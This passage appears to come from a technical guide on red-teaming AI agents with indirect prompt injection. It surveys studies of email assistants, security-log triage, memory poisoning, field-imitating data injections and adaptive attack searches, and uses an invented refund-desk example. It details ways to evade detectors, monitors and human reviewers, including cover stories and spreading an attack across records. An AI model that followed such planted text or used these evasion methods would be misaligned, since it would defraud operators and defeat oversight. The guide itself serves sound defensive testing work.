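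The fake drafting note shows why no guard can rely on style alone. Lawyers leave notes for each other in drafts and sometimes forget to delete them. In the planted note, the attacker claims that the parties dealt with service levels in separate letters, and asks automated tools to record that the contract has no service levels. An honest lawyer could leave a very similar note by mistake, and a dishonest one could claim to have done so. A reviewer can't tell from the wording which happened, but it can still avoid treating the note as decisive, or have a person look for the letters.

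Full language models did much better than the guards. Heimann and colleagues asked them to judge whom a passage addresses and what effect it would have. When Claude Haiku 4.5 screened the text and Claude Opus 4.8 checked whatever it flagged, the pair caught 90% of the attacks across nine kinds in the commercial contracts and raised no false alarms. But nobody rewrote the attacks to get past these two models, so the 90% applies only to the texts in the study. The study also didn't measure how often the attacks would have changed the review, and an attack that the models missed might have had no effect.

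### Getting the text in front of the agent

A hidden line in a paper or a contract reaches the reviewer because the reviewer reads the whole file. An agent that searches a mailbox may never open the attacker's email. Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025), in *LLMail-Inject*, describe a public contest in which 839 people tried to make an email assistant send a message without permission. The contest ran from December 2024 to April 2025 on models that are now old, but its design is still useful because it had four levels:

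1. The user asks for a summary of the two latest emails, and the attacker's comes second.
2. The user asks for a summary of the ten latest, and the attacker's is in the middle.
3. The user asks about a named project, and a search picks the ten most relevant emails.
4. The user asks about a budget, the search works as before, and the attacker must also get the assistant to copy a figure from another email.

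At the two higher levels, the attacker has to write an email that the search engine will retrieve and that will also manipulate the model. Some teams used the subject line to get the email retrieved. The search excluded few emails. In the main phase, the attacker's email reached the assistant in about 362,000 of 371,000 attempts, though that count includes the lower levels, where it always did. The participants also knew how the search worked and what the user would ask, so an outsider who had to guess the topic would probably do worse.

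The effect of position was less clear. Teams that attacked GPT-4o-mini did worst at the first level, even though the assistant had only two emails to read. Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest that long inputs may weaken the model's training to put trusted instructions first. But the second level changed both the number of emails and the position of the attack, so the result can't separate their effects. Teams also practised on one level and reused their techniques on the next, which could make the later levels look easier.

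Fewer than 1% of attempts succeeded from start to finish. The detectors caught about half of the emails that reached the assistant. The caught emails made the assistant call its email tool 19% of the time, compared with 4% for the emails the detectors missed. The paper reviewers showed the same trade-off between effectiveness and avoiding detection. A policy benefits from this trade-off only if its input check and its action check both work.

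An attacker can also lose because the agent finishes too early. Rashidi (2026), in *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, gave GPT-4o-mini 20 tasks that normally take three tool calls, and planted an injection in the result of the first call, the second, and so on up to the fifth. The study is small, but it records whether the agent reached the text:

| Injection in tool result | Runs that reached it | Runs that followed it | Success rate over 20 runs |
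|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 12 | 60% |
| 2 | 7 | 4 | 20% |
| 3 | 7 | 2 | 10% |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 0% |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 0% |

The attack success rate fell from 60% to 20% mostly because more agents never saw the injection. Among those that did see it, the share that followed it fell only from 67% to 57%. The zeros in the last two rows are weak evidence that the model resists the attack, because the tasks rarely lasted long enough for the agent to see the injection. Even if every agent had seen it, zero successes in 20 runs would be compatible with a true success rate of up to 16%.

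Rashidi points out that two-thirds of the successful injections were in the first tool result, and suggests that cleaning this result alone would prevent them. If the cleaning worked perfectly, 6 of the 100 attacks in a fixed suite spread evenly over the five positions would still succeed. But an attacker who knew the policy would put every injection in the second result and succeed 20% of the time.

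### Five passages at a time

Checking everything an agent has read may be impractical. In *ActGuard*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) propose checking only the passages most likely to have caused the agent's next action. At each step, the agent predicts one to three tools it may need next. If it then picks a tool it didn't predict, ActGuard looks for passages related to the call. It hides each one in turn and measures whether the unexpected tool becomes less likely compared with a predicted one. If the agent picks a predicted tool, the risk is in the details of the call, such as an account number, so ActGuard looks for passages that match those details.

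Either search returns at most five passages of 80 to 180 characters. A language model judges each passage and the text around it, and ActGuard deletes whatever the model considers malicious. The agent then chooses its action again. On AgentDyn, a benchmark with longer tasks than AgentDojo, this process cut the success rate of a standard attack on GPT-4o-mini from 51% to 2%.

An attacker could try to exploit the limit of five by flooding the search. Wang and colleagues tested this by planting many copies of the same injection. The attack success rate didn't rise, partly because ActGuard merges near-identical passages before it ranks them. Also, if a check misses some copies and the agent proposes the attacker's action again, that proposal triggers a new check. But the agent finished fewer of its users' tasks when there were many copies, because the repeated checks and corrections used up its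 allowed attempts.

Wang and colleagues don't count a stalled agent as a successful attack, because the agent never takes the action the attacker specified. Whether it should count depends on the attacker's goal in the threat model. Stalling a refund agent doesn't help a customer who wants $400, but it does help a competitor who wants the shop to stop paying refunds.

Identical copies are also the easiest kind of flood for ActGuard to handle. An attacker who had read about the merging would vary the passages. For example, he could mention his account number in several harmless sentences to try to push the one that matters down to sixth place. Wang and colleagues didn't test this. They did test an injection with an added sentence telling the checking model to treat the text as safe, and this didn't help the attacker either. But they used only one wording, so the result is weak evidence about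 an attacker who can try hundreds.

The same tactic works against human reviewers. Anyone can use up the supervisor's thirty daily reviews with honest requests for more than $50. A test of the refund desk should therefore include a day when forty such requests arrive before the attack.

### One attack in several steps

The attacks so far are mostly meant to make the agent do something wrong soon after it reads the text. A staged injection works through several steps, each of which can look reasonable. *Blocking at the Boundary* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent working through a list of refunds. Without an attack, it pays two and correctly marks a third order as already refunded. With the attack, the response to the first payment includes a planted summary claiming that the third order's earlier refund bounced. The agent checks the order number, amount and payee against real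 records, finds that they match, and refunds the order again, for $3,612.59. It finishes the rest of the work correctly and lists the payment in its report.

The study lets the attacker plant text in any of six places, which it calls surfaces:

- skills, which are instruction files that an agent loads for a type of task
- descriptions of tools
- observations, which are the results that tools return
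- the agent's memory
- files that already exist
- new files that the attacker creates

Only some of these hold documents, and a comparison of the same injection across surfaces needs a different kind of test. Liu and colleagues designed each attack for a particular task and surface. They used two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, on jobs such as handling orders, sorting mail and reviewing code, and built the attacks in matched pairs:

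1. The agent does an ordinary task without any attack, and the software records every step.
2. A language model reads the record and designs an attack, including the text, its place, the attacker's goal and the steps that should lead there.
3. The agent does the same task again from the same starting point. The planted text is the only deliberate change, and nobody adjusts it during the run.
4. Another model judges whether the text caused the agent to reach the attacker's goal. If it didn't, a diagnosis of the failure goes into a new design, within a limit of three attempts at most.

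After a final check by people, 479 pairs remained. The clean run in each pair shows what the agent would have done without the attack, so individual actions can be labeled. Of the 3,112 messages and tool calls in the benchmark, 1,140 helped the attacker. A reviewer has to pass or block an action after seeing only the run up to that point.

Liu and colleagues compared three reviewers that all use a language model. VIGIL checks whether an action fits what the user asked for. ARGUS checks whether trusted sources support it. Path-aligned attribution (PAA), their own method, breaks the action into parts, such as the payee and the amount. It then traces which text supplied each part and which text persuaded the agent to act. With Claude Sonnet 5 as the model, the results for tool calls were:

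| Reviewer | Attack actions blocked, Claude Code | Other actions blocked, Claude Code | Attack actions blocked, Codex | Other actions blocked, Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VIGIL | 29.7% | 20.9% | 50.4% | 28.5% |
| ARGUS | 75.4% | 48.1% | 77.8% | 20.0% |
| PAA | 86.9% | 7.0% | 87.5% | 7.1% |

VIGIL's low score makes sense for attacks like the bounced refund, because the user asked the agent to pay refunds. ARGUS catches far more, but on Claude Code it also blocks almost half of the actions it should allow. Neither reviews the agent's final message. When the benchmark includes those messages and counts each one as passed, ARGUS blocks only 44% to 47% of attack actions, while PAA stays at 86%.

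Even a low rate of false blocks adds up over a long task. PAA interrupted 5% to 7% of the clean runs in which it could have stopped an action midway, and withheld the finished result in 8% to 14% of all clean runs. It is also known to let planted text through when the text looks like ordinary data and nothing else in the record contradicts it, so the false story about the broken kettle would get past PAA too.

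The 479 attacks can't show how often staged injection works, because Liu and colleagues kept only the ones that succeeded. They also don't show how the reviewers would handle an attacker who knew about them. The design process adapted each attack to the task and the agent, but no reviewer was active during the runs, so the benchmark is a fixed suite for the reviewers. A tester can make this process adaptive to a reviewer by switching the reviewer on in the third step and including its decisions in the diagnosis.

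## Testing attacks placed in records, and how they differ from documents

A record is an entry with named fields, such as a database row, a support ticket, a line in a log or a note in an agent's memory. A record-placed campaign is a series of injections in such fields, as when the customer at the refund desk writes them in the delivery notes on his orders. This is also a working label without a sharp boundary, because a ticket is a record but its description field can hold a whole letter. The most important feature for a test is that the injected text reaches the agent as one value among others, most of which the operator's own software supplied.

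Outsiders rarely have permission to edit a company's database, but ordinary software copies their words into it all day:

- **Forms:** a checkout page saves the customer's delivery note with the order.
- **Tickets:** an email to a help address becomes a ticket, and the sender's words become its subject and description.
- **Log entries:** a web server logs the name that a visitor's browser gives for itself, and a security log keeps the commands that people type.
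- **Stored memories:** an agent reads an email and saves a summary of it for later.

The software then adds fields that the outsider can't set, such as the time, the price or the account number, so the finished record looks like the operator's own data.

### Cover stories in a security log

Security teams get more alerts than they can read, so some use a language model to close the harmless ones. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) tested this on a simulated company with 200 staff and 35 kinds of log, modelled on what Google has published about its systems. Software groups suspicious events into alerts. The model reads each alert with up to 25 of the events behind it, and is told to treat every field as untrusted data. If it judges the alert harmless with a confidence of at least 0.7, the alert closes and no analyst sees it.

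An intruder can control some of the logged fields, including the path of the program he runs, the command he types and the reason he gives for using emergency access. Canale first filled such fields with fixed texts that read like instructions, for example an order to classify the event as harmless, and compared each case with the same case without the text. Even when every field open to the intruder contained such text, Gemini 3.1 flash-lite, a small Google model, closed only one case because of it and kept open three that it would otherwise have closed. The larger Gemini 4 closed none because of the text and rated the injected cases as malicious. Verdicts flipped in about 10% of cases for other reasons, so these small differences mean little.

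Canale then let a language model play an adaptive attacker. It wrote a text for the fields the intruder controls, learned only the triage model's verdict, and tried again:

| Triage model | Attacks closed without any injection | Others closed on the first try | Others closed within all tries | The same, with the harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 flash-lite | 19 of 46 | 22% | 56% (eight tries) | 30% |
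| Gemini 4 | 4 of 28 | 17% | 17% (four tries) | 8% |

The harness is ordinary code that lets the model close an alert only if its confidence is at least 0.9 and the alert's risk score is below 0.9. It roughly halved the attacker's success on both models.

The percentages leave out the attacks that the model closed without any injection. This matters a great deal for flash-lite, which closed 41% of the attacks that way. A tester who skipped the clean run and counted all 46 attacks would conclude that the injections hid about 34 of them, or 74%, when they hid only about 15. The Gemini 4 figures rest on few cases. Its 17% is four attacks out of 24, which the harness reduced to two.

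The texts that worked were cover stories. One described the use of a debugger as an approved emergency fix, another made a command look like a routine health check, and a third added a ticket number to a justification. They worked because the triage model has to decide whether an unusual event has an innocent explanation, and the justification field exists to hold one. The model can do its job while ignoring orders in that field, but the field would be useless if it ignored explanations too. Canale points out that telling the model to treat every field as data doesn't help against these attacks, because a false explanation is already data.

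An order to the model looks out of place in a log, because an honest engineer would have no reason to write one there. A ticket number looks normal, but the number alone doesn't show whether the ticket is real. The policy has to require a lookup that confirms the ticket exists and covers this person and this machine.

Canale's complete system leaves the model less to decide because code sends the most serious alerts straight to analysts. In three simulated runs, this alone brought them 102 of the 127 attacks that the software had detected. The adaptive attacker tried to hide seven attacks that did depend on the model's decision, with four rounds of feedback for each. Gemini 4 closed the targeted alert twice, but both attacks had set off another alert that the attacker couldn't influence, so analysts still heard about all seven. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because zero successes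 in seven attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 35%, and the attacker was a small model with a capped budget. In three further runs, Gemini 4 kept four attacks from reaching the analysts even though nobody was trying to persuade it.

### A false claim beside a true record

If a cover story contains no instruction, it is unclear whether it counts as an injection. *Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) counts outside text as an injection if it is meant to influence a decision that its source has no authority to determine. In the paper's main example, a user asks an agent to settle a dispute about a damaged item and names the platform's order record as the basis for the refund. The record lists $899.99, so the buyer's evidence claiming $1,074.99 is an injection, however politely it is worded.

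By this definition, the false story about the broken kettle may not be an injection. If the shop's rules accept the customer's word about damage, the customer is lying about something he has the authority to report. The shop needs independent evidence, such as a photograph, which an injection filter can't provide.

The buyer's evidence is free text, so this is not a record-placed attack in the narrow sense. It tests whether an agent will let a stranger's text outweigh a record. Zhang and colleagues built 90 such cases in three simulated settings: office work, software maintenance and an online marketplace. For each case they kept the task, the place of the text and the harmful outcome the same, and varied what the text misstated. The table gives the average attack success rate over five models, alone and with a defence in which a language model removes suspicious text from tool results:

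| What the text misstates | In the refund case | No defence | With removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The goal | The agent should pay the higher sum | 15.0% | 2.4% |
| The rule | Policy adds repair costs to the refund | 21.2% | 5.4% |
| The consequences | A lower refund will cause a chargeback | 13.7% | 2.7% |
| The available actions | The system can't process a lower sum | 19.0% | 3.9% |
| The meaning of a value | The recorded price leaves out an allowance | 12.4% | 9.5% |
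| The current state | The authorised total is the higher sum | 18.6% | 12.1% |

The removal step works well against text about the goal, which resembles a classic injection, but much less well against false claims. A fixed suite made up of instructions would therefore estimate the remaining risk at 2.4%, even though a plain false statement about the authorised total gets through five times as often.

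Progent, a defence that limits the tools and arguments an agent may use for each task, only reduced the average attack success rate from 17.0% to 15.4%, because the task required a refund anyway and only the amount was wrong. CaMeL, which tracks the origin of every value and accepts amounts and recipients only from trusted fields, cut the rate to 1.3%. But it also reduced the share of tasks the agent completed when there was no attack from 95.3% to 13.3%. A monitor that caps each refund at the price paid applies the same idea to a single value, with a much smaller loss of completed tasks.

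Zhang and colleagues also checked whether the result depended on how the attacks were worded. A model rewrote the attacks for up to three rounds to get them past a detector, and false claims about the state remained harder to catch than claims about the goal. However, the detector was a separate one that saw only the planted item, and the model rewrote the attacks to avoid detection rather than to change the refund. An attacker who could observe refunds and revise his claims might do better than any of these figures.

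### Text that imitates another field

The buyer's claim openly conflicts with the order record. An attacker can also try to make his text look like part of the record. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) starts from the fact that a record mixes trusted and untrusted fields. In an email, the mail service fills in the sender's address and the sender writes the body. In the text the model receives, only punctuation and labels show where each field begins.

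In an agent data injection, the attacker imitates that punctuation inside a field he controls. The body of his email might contain what looks like the end of the message and the start of a new one from a colleague. Choi and colleagues found that models often accept imitations that ordinary software would reject, including ones already marked as plain text. Across six models, the attack worked in 31.3% to 43.3% of trials on JSON, a common format for records, and in 33.3% to 100% of trials on the structure of web pages.

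The attack also worked on commercial agents. A comment on a software project could pass as the maintainer's and get a coding agent to run harmful commands. A product review could contain a fake page element that made a web agent click where the attacker wanted. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic acknowledged the flaws. The attacker has to know the format in which the agent receives its data, and that requirement belongs in the threat model.

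Against leading defences, conventional instruction injections succeeded in 0.0% to 0.7% of trials, while data injections, which contain no instructions, succeeded in up to 50.0%. The 50.0% figure is the worst case, so the typical gap may be much smaller. It still shows that a defence can block nearly every attack in a suite of instruction injections and fail in half of trials with data injections.

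At the refund desk, the customer could write a delivery note that appears to end early and continue with a field recording a supervisor's approval. The 200 characters he is allowed may well be enough for this. A supervisor who opened the order would see the text in the delivery notes box and recognize it as the customer's, but the agent might read it as an approval. Code that looks up approvals in the database would find none, because the text is stored as part of the note. The shop should therefore test checks that rely on the agent's account of a record, as well as checks that read the record directly.

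### Checking a memory before the agent saves it

An agent with long-term memory writes its own records, and an outsider can influence them without access to the memory. In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) sent office assistants an email or a calendar invitation containing a false statement, for instance that a colleague had a new address. If the assistant saved the statement and the user later asked it to write to the colleague, it could retrieve the false address and send the message to the attacker. Across 16 scenarios, five memory systems and four models, the assistants saved the planted content about 98% of the time, and it changed their later behaviour about 60% of the time.

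The attacker can test his email without seeing the assistant's memory. In the procedure that Torres and colleagues describe, he searches a public collection of emails for ones that resemble the request he expects, then rewrites his own email until a similarity score is high enough. This makes the assistant more likely to retrieve his email when that request arrives.

Torres and colleagues propose reviewing each memory before the assistant saves it, and their middle setting shows how a defence-aware attacker would read such a policy. A language model scores the candidate memory from 0 to 1 on four points, and code combines the scores:

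*usefulness = 0.6 × future utility + 0.4 × trust*

*vulnerability = type × (1 − origin)*

The assistant saves a memory if its usefulness is above 0.4 and its vulnerability is below 0.6. An instruction has a type score of 1.0, while contact information scores 0.1. An email from an untrusted sender has an origin score of 0.2.

An instruction in such an email therefore has a vulnerability of 1.0 × 0.8, or 0.8, and the code rejects it. A colleague's supposed new address in the same email has a vulnerability of 0.1 × 0.8, or 0.08, so an attacker can pass the vulnerability test by writing a contact detail instead of an instruction. He also has to make the address seem important, because the assistant would reject it if the model rated it only moderately useful and gave it no trust. If the model rates it essential for future tasks, its usefulness is at least 0.6 even with no trust, and the assistant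 saves it.

The strictest setting closes much of this gap. One model explicitly checks whether a memory could redirect messages, and a second looks for signs that the attacker has manipulated the first. A separate screen can also check memories when the assistant retrieves them. Torres and colleagues report that their defence greatly reduces the attack's success with little loss of the assistant's usefulness. A test of any such policy should include false facts and contact details as well as instructions, since the scoring may treat them very differently.

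Reviewing memories one at a time has a further weakness, which Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *MemPoison*, measured with 1,227 cases on ten models. Some cases plant one openly harmful record. Others split the attack into several harmless-looking records. In one example, an attacker mentions on separate occasions that the company has two systems for releasing software, that the new one is faster, and that the new one has a certain address. The remaining cases plant a dormant record, which matters only in a particular situation, such as the preparation of a month-end report. The table shows how often the agent's later answer matched what the attacker wanted:

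| Planted memory | No defence | Consistency check before saving | Model judge before saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| One openly harmful record | 45.4% | 4.8% | 12.1% |
| Several harmless-looking records | 51.7% | 22.5% | 22.4% |
| One dormant record | 76.7% | 27.8% | 19.2% |

The consistency check stops most of the openly harmful records but lets through far more of the others. It would appear very effective on a suite that contained only single, obvious attacks. These cases are also a fixed suite, because nobody revised them to get past the checks, so a determined attacker could probably get more through in every row.

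Splitting an attack also gives it another way to fail, because the agent has to retrieve all the pieces together. With checks before saving, 38.6% of split attacks got into memory but failed at retrieval. A defence that favours reliable sources when retrieving memories cut the success rate of split attacks from 51.7% to 17.0%, but that of single harmful records only from 45.4% to 43.7%. A memory policy therefore benefits from checks both before saving and at retrieval.

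### The same text in 36 places

The attacks on logs, order records and memories differ in both wording and placement, so we can't tell from their success rates which placement is more dangerous. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested placement more directly in *Where You Inject Matters*. They kept the injected text the same and moved it among 36 places in coding projects, office applications and simulated workplaces based on AgentDojo. They counted a trial only if the agent had read the text.

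The placement of injected instructions clearly affected how often attacks succeeded. An agent running GPT-5.4 followed the instructions 2.6 times as often when they were in a coding project's README or to-do file as when they were in a code or data file. In the simulated workplaces, where the target was the older GPT-4o, attacks succeeded 51.2% of the time when the instructions were at the end of an item and 39.5% when they were at the start.

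The study doesn't separate documents from records. It pools local files with the memo field of a bank transfer, counts a feedback column in a shared spreadsheet as a cloud document, and groups tables with plain text as data files. The closest comparison is between a team's wiki page and a ticket's description field. GPT-5.4 ran one office task 1,440 times, reading the sources in varying order. The injected text succeeded 4.1% of the time on the wiki page and 1.4% in the ticket, but the 95% confidence intervals overlap (2.4% to 6.9% and 0.4% to 4.8%). Even a clear difference might reflect how the agent uses the two applications rather than the difference between a page and a field.

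Counting only the trials in which the agent read the text also leaves out part of the risk. Gemini 3.1 Pro opened the README and the to-do file in fewer than 5% of its runs, but opened code and data files in 77% to 88%. An attacker might do better by putting the text where it is less persuasive but the agent nearly always reads it.

Which places are most vulnerable can also depend on the injected text. Guo and colleagues trained an attacker against GPT-4o to choose both the wording and the place, then used it on GPT-5.4 without further training. It succeeded in 33.3% of 30 new cases. Three standard templates succeeded in none, even in the places the trained attacker had chosen. A place where standard templates always fail may therefore still be vulnerable to other text.

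A simple ranking of places from earlier trials is a good starting point for a tester with few attempts. With one attempt in the simulated workplaces, choosing by this ranking found a successful place 53% of the time, compared with 42% when GPT-5.4 chose.

The shop could run the missing comparison itself by putting the same 150-character text in a customer's message and in a delivery note, repeating each version many times, and recording each step from reading to payment. It should also search for the text that works best in each place, because an attacker has no reason to use the same wording in both.

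The two kinds of placement tend to differ in these ways, though a long ticket or a saved email can have features of both:

| | Document | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Write access | Anyone who can send a file or publish a page | Anyone whose words a form, log or agent copies into a field |
| Space and format | Long free text, with room for hidden passages | Often a short value in a set format |
| Unit of review | A file, or passages from it | One entry, or an alert that combines several |
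| Trust given to the source | Usually recognisable as a stranger's text | Easy to mistake for the operator's data |
| Persistence | Often ends with the task | Lasts until someone deletes or corrects it |
| Feedback to the attacker | Often a prompt reply or visible result | Often delayed, or limited to a verdict |
| What a human reviewer sees | The displayed page, perhaps without hidden text | A value in a labelled box, often without the related entries |

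A test of attacks placed in records needs to run long enough for the agent to return to an old entry, and to include enough entries to show whether the reviewer connects them.

### Twenty records and a 5% sample

Suppose the shop reviews a random 5% of its stored delivery notes. If the customer plants one note, the chance that a reviewer sees it is 5%. If he plants twenty, the chance that a reviewer sees none of them is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so the chance that a reviewer sees at least one is about 64%.

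Whether this deters him depends on what happens next. Suppose that each note would work 10% of the time without review, that the notes succeed or fail independently, and that a reviewer always recognises a planted note before it takes effect. The customer needs only one to work. The reviewer might delete just the note she has found, or she might find and cancel every note from the same campaign:

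| Notes planted | Chance that a reviewer sees at least one | Success if she deletes only that note | Success if she cancels them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| 10 | 40% | 63% | 39% |
| 20 | 64% | 86% | 31% |
| 50 | 92% | 99% | 8% |

If the shop treats every note separately, spreading across more notes always helps the customer. He is more likely to lose at least one, but he also has more left. If one discovery ends the whole campaign, he does best with about ten or eleven notes, and slightly worse with fifty than with one.

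The 64% is the chance that a reviewer looks at one or more of the twenty planted notes, and she may not recognise a note as an attack when she sees it. If a good cover story fools her half the time, the chance that she catches at least one falls to 40%. Delay also helps the attacker, because a review at the end of the month can't stop a refund that the agent paid on the second day, although it may stop the next one.

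The calculation changes if the attack needs every piece, as with the split memories. The chance that all three pieces escape a 5% sample is 86%, compared with 95% for a single record. Splitting then helps the attacker only if each piece looks more innocent than a single record would. The agent must also retrieve all three pieces for the attack to work.

Spreading out a campaign exposes it most clearly when the policy links records that share a person, a device or an account. In Canale's simulated company, passing suspicion along these links raised the detection rate for attacks that crossed several systems from 62% to 81%, within the same limit of ten false alarms a day. For attacks confined to one system, the rate rose only from 63% to 66%.

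The shop could link delivery notes by customer account and by the bank account named in each refund. Twenty notes that all point to one new bank account would then stand out, even if each looked harmless on its own. To avoid that pattern, the customer would have to open twenty bank accounts, one for each note.

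## Tuning an attack through repeated trials

In most of the tests on documents and records so far, somebody wrote the attack once and nobody revised it after it failed. A tester can make almost any of those attacks adaptive by putting it through a loop:

1. Take a starting text, called a seed, such as an attack from a fixed suite.
2. Run it against the whole system in a sandbox, which is a copy with invented customers and no real money. The copy must include the review policy, because otherwise the search learns how to persuade the agent but not how to get past the checks.
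3. Record how far the attack got through the four steps: reading, input checks, the agent's proposal and review.
4. Revise the attack in light of that record.
5. Keep the versions that got furthest and drop the others.
6. Return to step 2 until an attack succeeds or the attempt budget runs out.

The refund desk's supervisor can't judge hundreds of test cases for every attack, so a human reviewer is hard to include in the search. A tester could use a language model to apply her written criteria during the search, then show her only the best candidate attacks, mixed with honest cases.

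### Three rounds at the refund desk

In an invented example, a tester plays a customer who bought a $400 mixer and a $45 kettle last year. Both are past the return date, so the shop owes him nothing. The tester starts with a stock injection and revises it three times:

| Attempt | What changed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing yet: a stock injection in the ticket demands $400 in a new account | The input scan flagged the ticket |
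| 2 | Tone: the demand became a plain statement | The agent read it and rejected the refund as too late |
| 3 | Relevance: the statement now concerned the return date | The agent proposed the payment and the supervisor refused it |
| 4 | Target and place: $45 for the kettle, to the original card, through the delivery note | The shop paid |

The first two revisions changed only the wording, first to get past the scan and then to persuade the agent. The third avoided the supervisor, which required knowing the $50 threshold, the rule about new accounts and the fact that nobody scans delivery notes. A search that could only reword the text might have been stuck at attempt 3 until the budget ran out. The tester should therefore let the search change anything the attacker controls under the threat model.

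### What the attacker learns from a failure

How quickly the loop gets anywhere depends on what the attacker sees after each attempt. After attempt 3, for example, he could receive any of these:

| Feedback | What he learns |
|---|---|
| Success or failure only | No money arrived |
| The reviewer's verdict | The supervisor refused a payment, so the agent must have proposed one |
| The reviewer's reasons | The amount was above $50 and the account was new |
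| A full transcript | Also which passages the agent relied on, and how the ticket looks to the agent |

With the first kind of feedback, attempts 1, 2 and 3 look identical to the attacker, so he may keep rewriting a text that already persuades the agent, when the problem is the amount. He can learn from the verdict that the wording works, and from the reasons what to change instead.

A transcript also helps the attacker make the injected text fit the document around it. *AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) describes a search tool, AutoPI, that shows its attacking model the surrounding document, with the previous injection masked, so that the next version can match the document's style. When the tool rewrites a failed attack, a second model reads the transcript, picks the cause of failure from a fixed list and adds one factual sentence. This second model doesn't suggest a remedy, so the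 attacking model is free to find one.

To measure how much the feedback matters, a tester can make the same kind of comparison as for knowledge of the policy, running the search once with transcripts and once with only success or failure reported. If the results are close, hiding the reviewer's reasons from customers gives little protection.

### Detected or ignored

An attack that the scan catches and one that the agent ignores have both failed, but they need opposite revisions. Geng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *PIArena*, built a search around this difference. An attacking model first rewrites the injection in ten different styles, several versions of each. If none works, it revises one version of each style according to what went wrong:

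- If the defence detected or removed the text, the model makes it subtler.
- If the text got through and the target model ignored it, the attacking model makes it more insistent.
- If the cause is unclear, the attacking model examines the response and decides for itself.

The first two revisions conflict, so the loop has to find wording subtle enough to evade the detector but persuasive enough to work on the target.

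Geng and colleagues tested the search on 1,700 cases from 13 datasets, most of them questions or summaries. An attack succeeded if the answer did what the attacker wanted, such as including a phishing link. The target and the attacking model were both Qwen3-4B, a small open model, except that SecAlign++ is itself a model, trained to ignore planted instructions. The table gives averages over the datasets, with the ordinary task score in the second column:

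| Defence | Task score with no attack | Success of a fixed template | Success of the tuned attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 72% | 99% |
| PISanitizer, which removes suspected injections | 74% | 4% | 86% |
| PromptGuard, a classifier | 66% | 25% | 92% |
| PIGuard, a classifier | 72% | 22% | 79% |
| SecAlign++ | 58% | 7% | 21% |
| Attention Tracker, which looks for injections in the model's internal activity | 15% | 0% | 1% |

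PISanitizer looks like the best choice against the fixed template, because it stops nearly everything without hurting performance on ordinary work. It does little better than no defence when the attack is tuned. Attention Tracker stops both attacks, but largely because it rejects legitimate material too.

Geng and colleagues also compared their search with PAIR and TAP, two older methods in which a model rewrites its failed attacks. On one set of questions, both methods beat PISanitizer in 5% of cases, while the new search beat it in 85%. PAIR and TAP were designed to make chatbots break their safety rules, so they may be less suited to this task. The comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from the ten styles and how much came from sorting failures by stage.

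The search is quick. On another set of questions, it needed an average of between one and two rounds for six of seven defences and 4.6 for SecAlign++, at about eight seconds per case. But in the published procedure, a single round of revision can query the defended model up to twenty times, so a customer limited to twenty tickets a month could use all of them in one round.

Some of the feedback is also unavailable to an outsider. For defences that clean the text, the search checks whether the injection is still in the cleaned version. The refund desk's tester can see that version in the sandbox, but a customer at the shop can't.

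### When the attacker sees only the outcome

An attacker can still make progress through search when the only feedback is whether each attack worked. *Adaptive Attacks Expose Superficial Defenses and User-Underspecification Limits in LLM Agents* (2026) introduces AutoDojo, an extension of AgentDojo for this kind of attacker. The attacker knows the general kinds of defence, but not which one the agent has or what the user will ask for.

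AutoDojo tries each text on several user requests that would lead the agent to read it, because a single success or failure is weak evidence of how well the text works. The text's score is the share of requests for which it works, so three out of eight gives 38%. A language model reads a leaderboard of these scores, guesses what kind of defence is active, recommends a direction and writes one new text. If recent attempts have brought no improvement, it has to switch strategies.

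AutoDojo tested its attack against nine defences and five agent models in three of AgentDojo's four environments, and it succeeded much more often than the standard fixed attack against nearly all the defences. Against one filter that had reduced the fixed attack's success rate to 0%, the tuned attack succeeded in 28% of cases overall, and in 64% of those where the user left the choice of action to the text, as in a request to do whatever is on a to-do list. An injection can pass for another item on such a list, so the filter has no instruction-like passage to catch.

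A test should therefore also vary the user's request. The refund worker names the action but leaves the agent to get the amount from the tickets and order records. If she asked the agent to "deal with" the morning's messages, more attacks would probably get past the same policy.

AutoDojo is easy to use because it needs no special training and no access to the model's internals, but it can take many runs of the agent. Scoring one attack text on eight requests takes eight runs. An outsider can't replay eight users' requests on the live system, so the method models an attacker who rehearses on a copy and then sends the finished text.

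### An attacker who knows the defence

*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests its own defence against an attacker who knows how the defence works, knows the user's request and sees everything the agent reads and produces, including the defence's responses. The researchers consider such an attacker unlikely in practice and use this scenario as a stress test.

AttriGuard checks each tool call that the agent proposes. It reruns the agent from the same point with a version of the outside text that keeps the information but weakens anything that works like a command. If the agent proposes much the same call, the user's request was probably the cause, and AttriGuard allows the call. If the call disappears or changes substantially, AttriGuard blocks it.

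In tests by He, Zhu and colleagues, fixed attacks never succeeded. For the adaptive test, they adapted the attack framework of Nasr and colleagues. They mention genetic algorithms as one method an adaptive attacker could use. A genetic algorithm keeps a population of texts, combines and alters the ones that score best, and repeats this over many generations. With a large query budget, the optimised attacks succeeded in 6.6% of cases when the agent ran Gemini 2.5. Against other defences that had done well on fixed attacks, they succeeded in 29.5% to 82.0% of cases.

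The search broke the other defences, so the 6.6% is less likely to reflect a weak search and is better evidence that AttriGuard is harder to beat. The figure could still be too low if the search suited the other defences better, and AttriGuard's developers also ran the attack on it.

The description of AttriGuard suggests that a defence-aware attacker would next try false facts, which may survive the second run because it removes commands but keeps information. If a customer lies about a broken kettle, the agent will probably propose the refund in both runs. The attacker could also target tasks in which the user lets outside text decide the action completely. He, Zhu and colleagues exclude these tasks, and AutoDojo's attack did especially well on similar ones. An operator whose users make such requests can't rely on the 6.6%.

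### Training a model to write attacks

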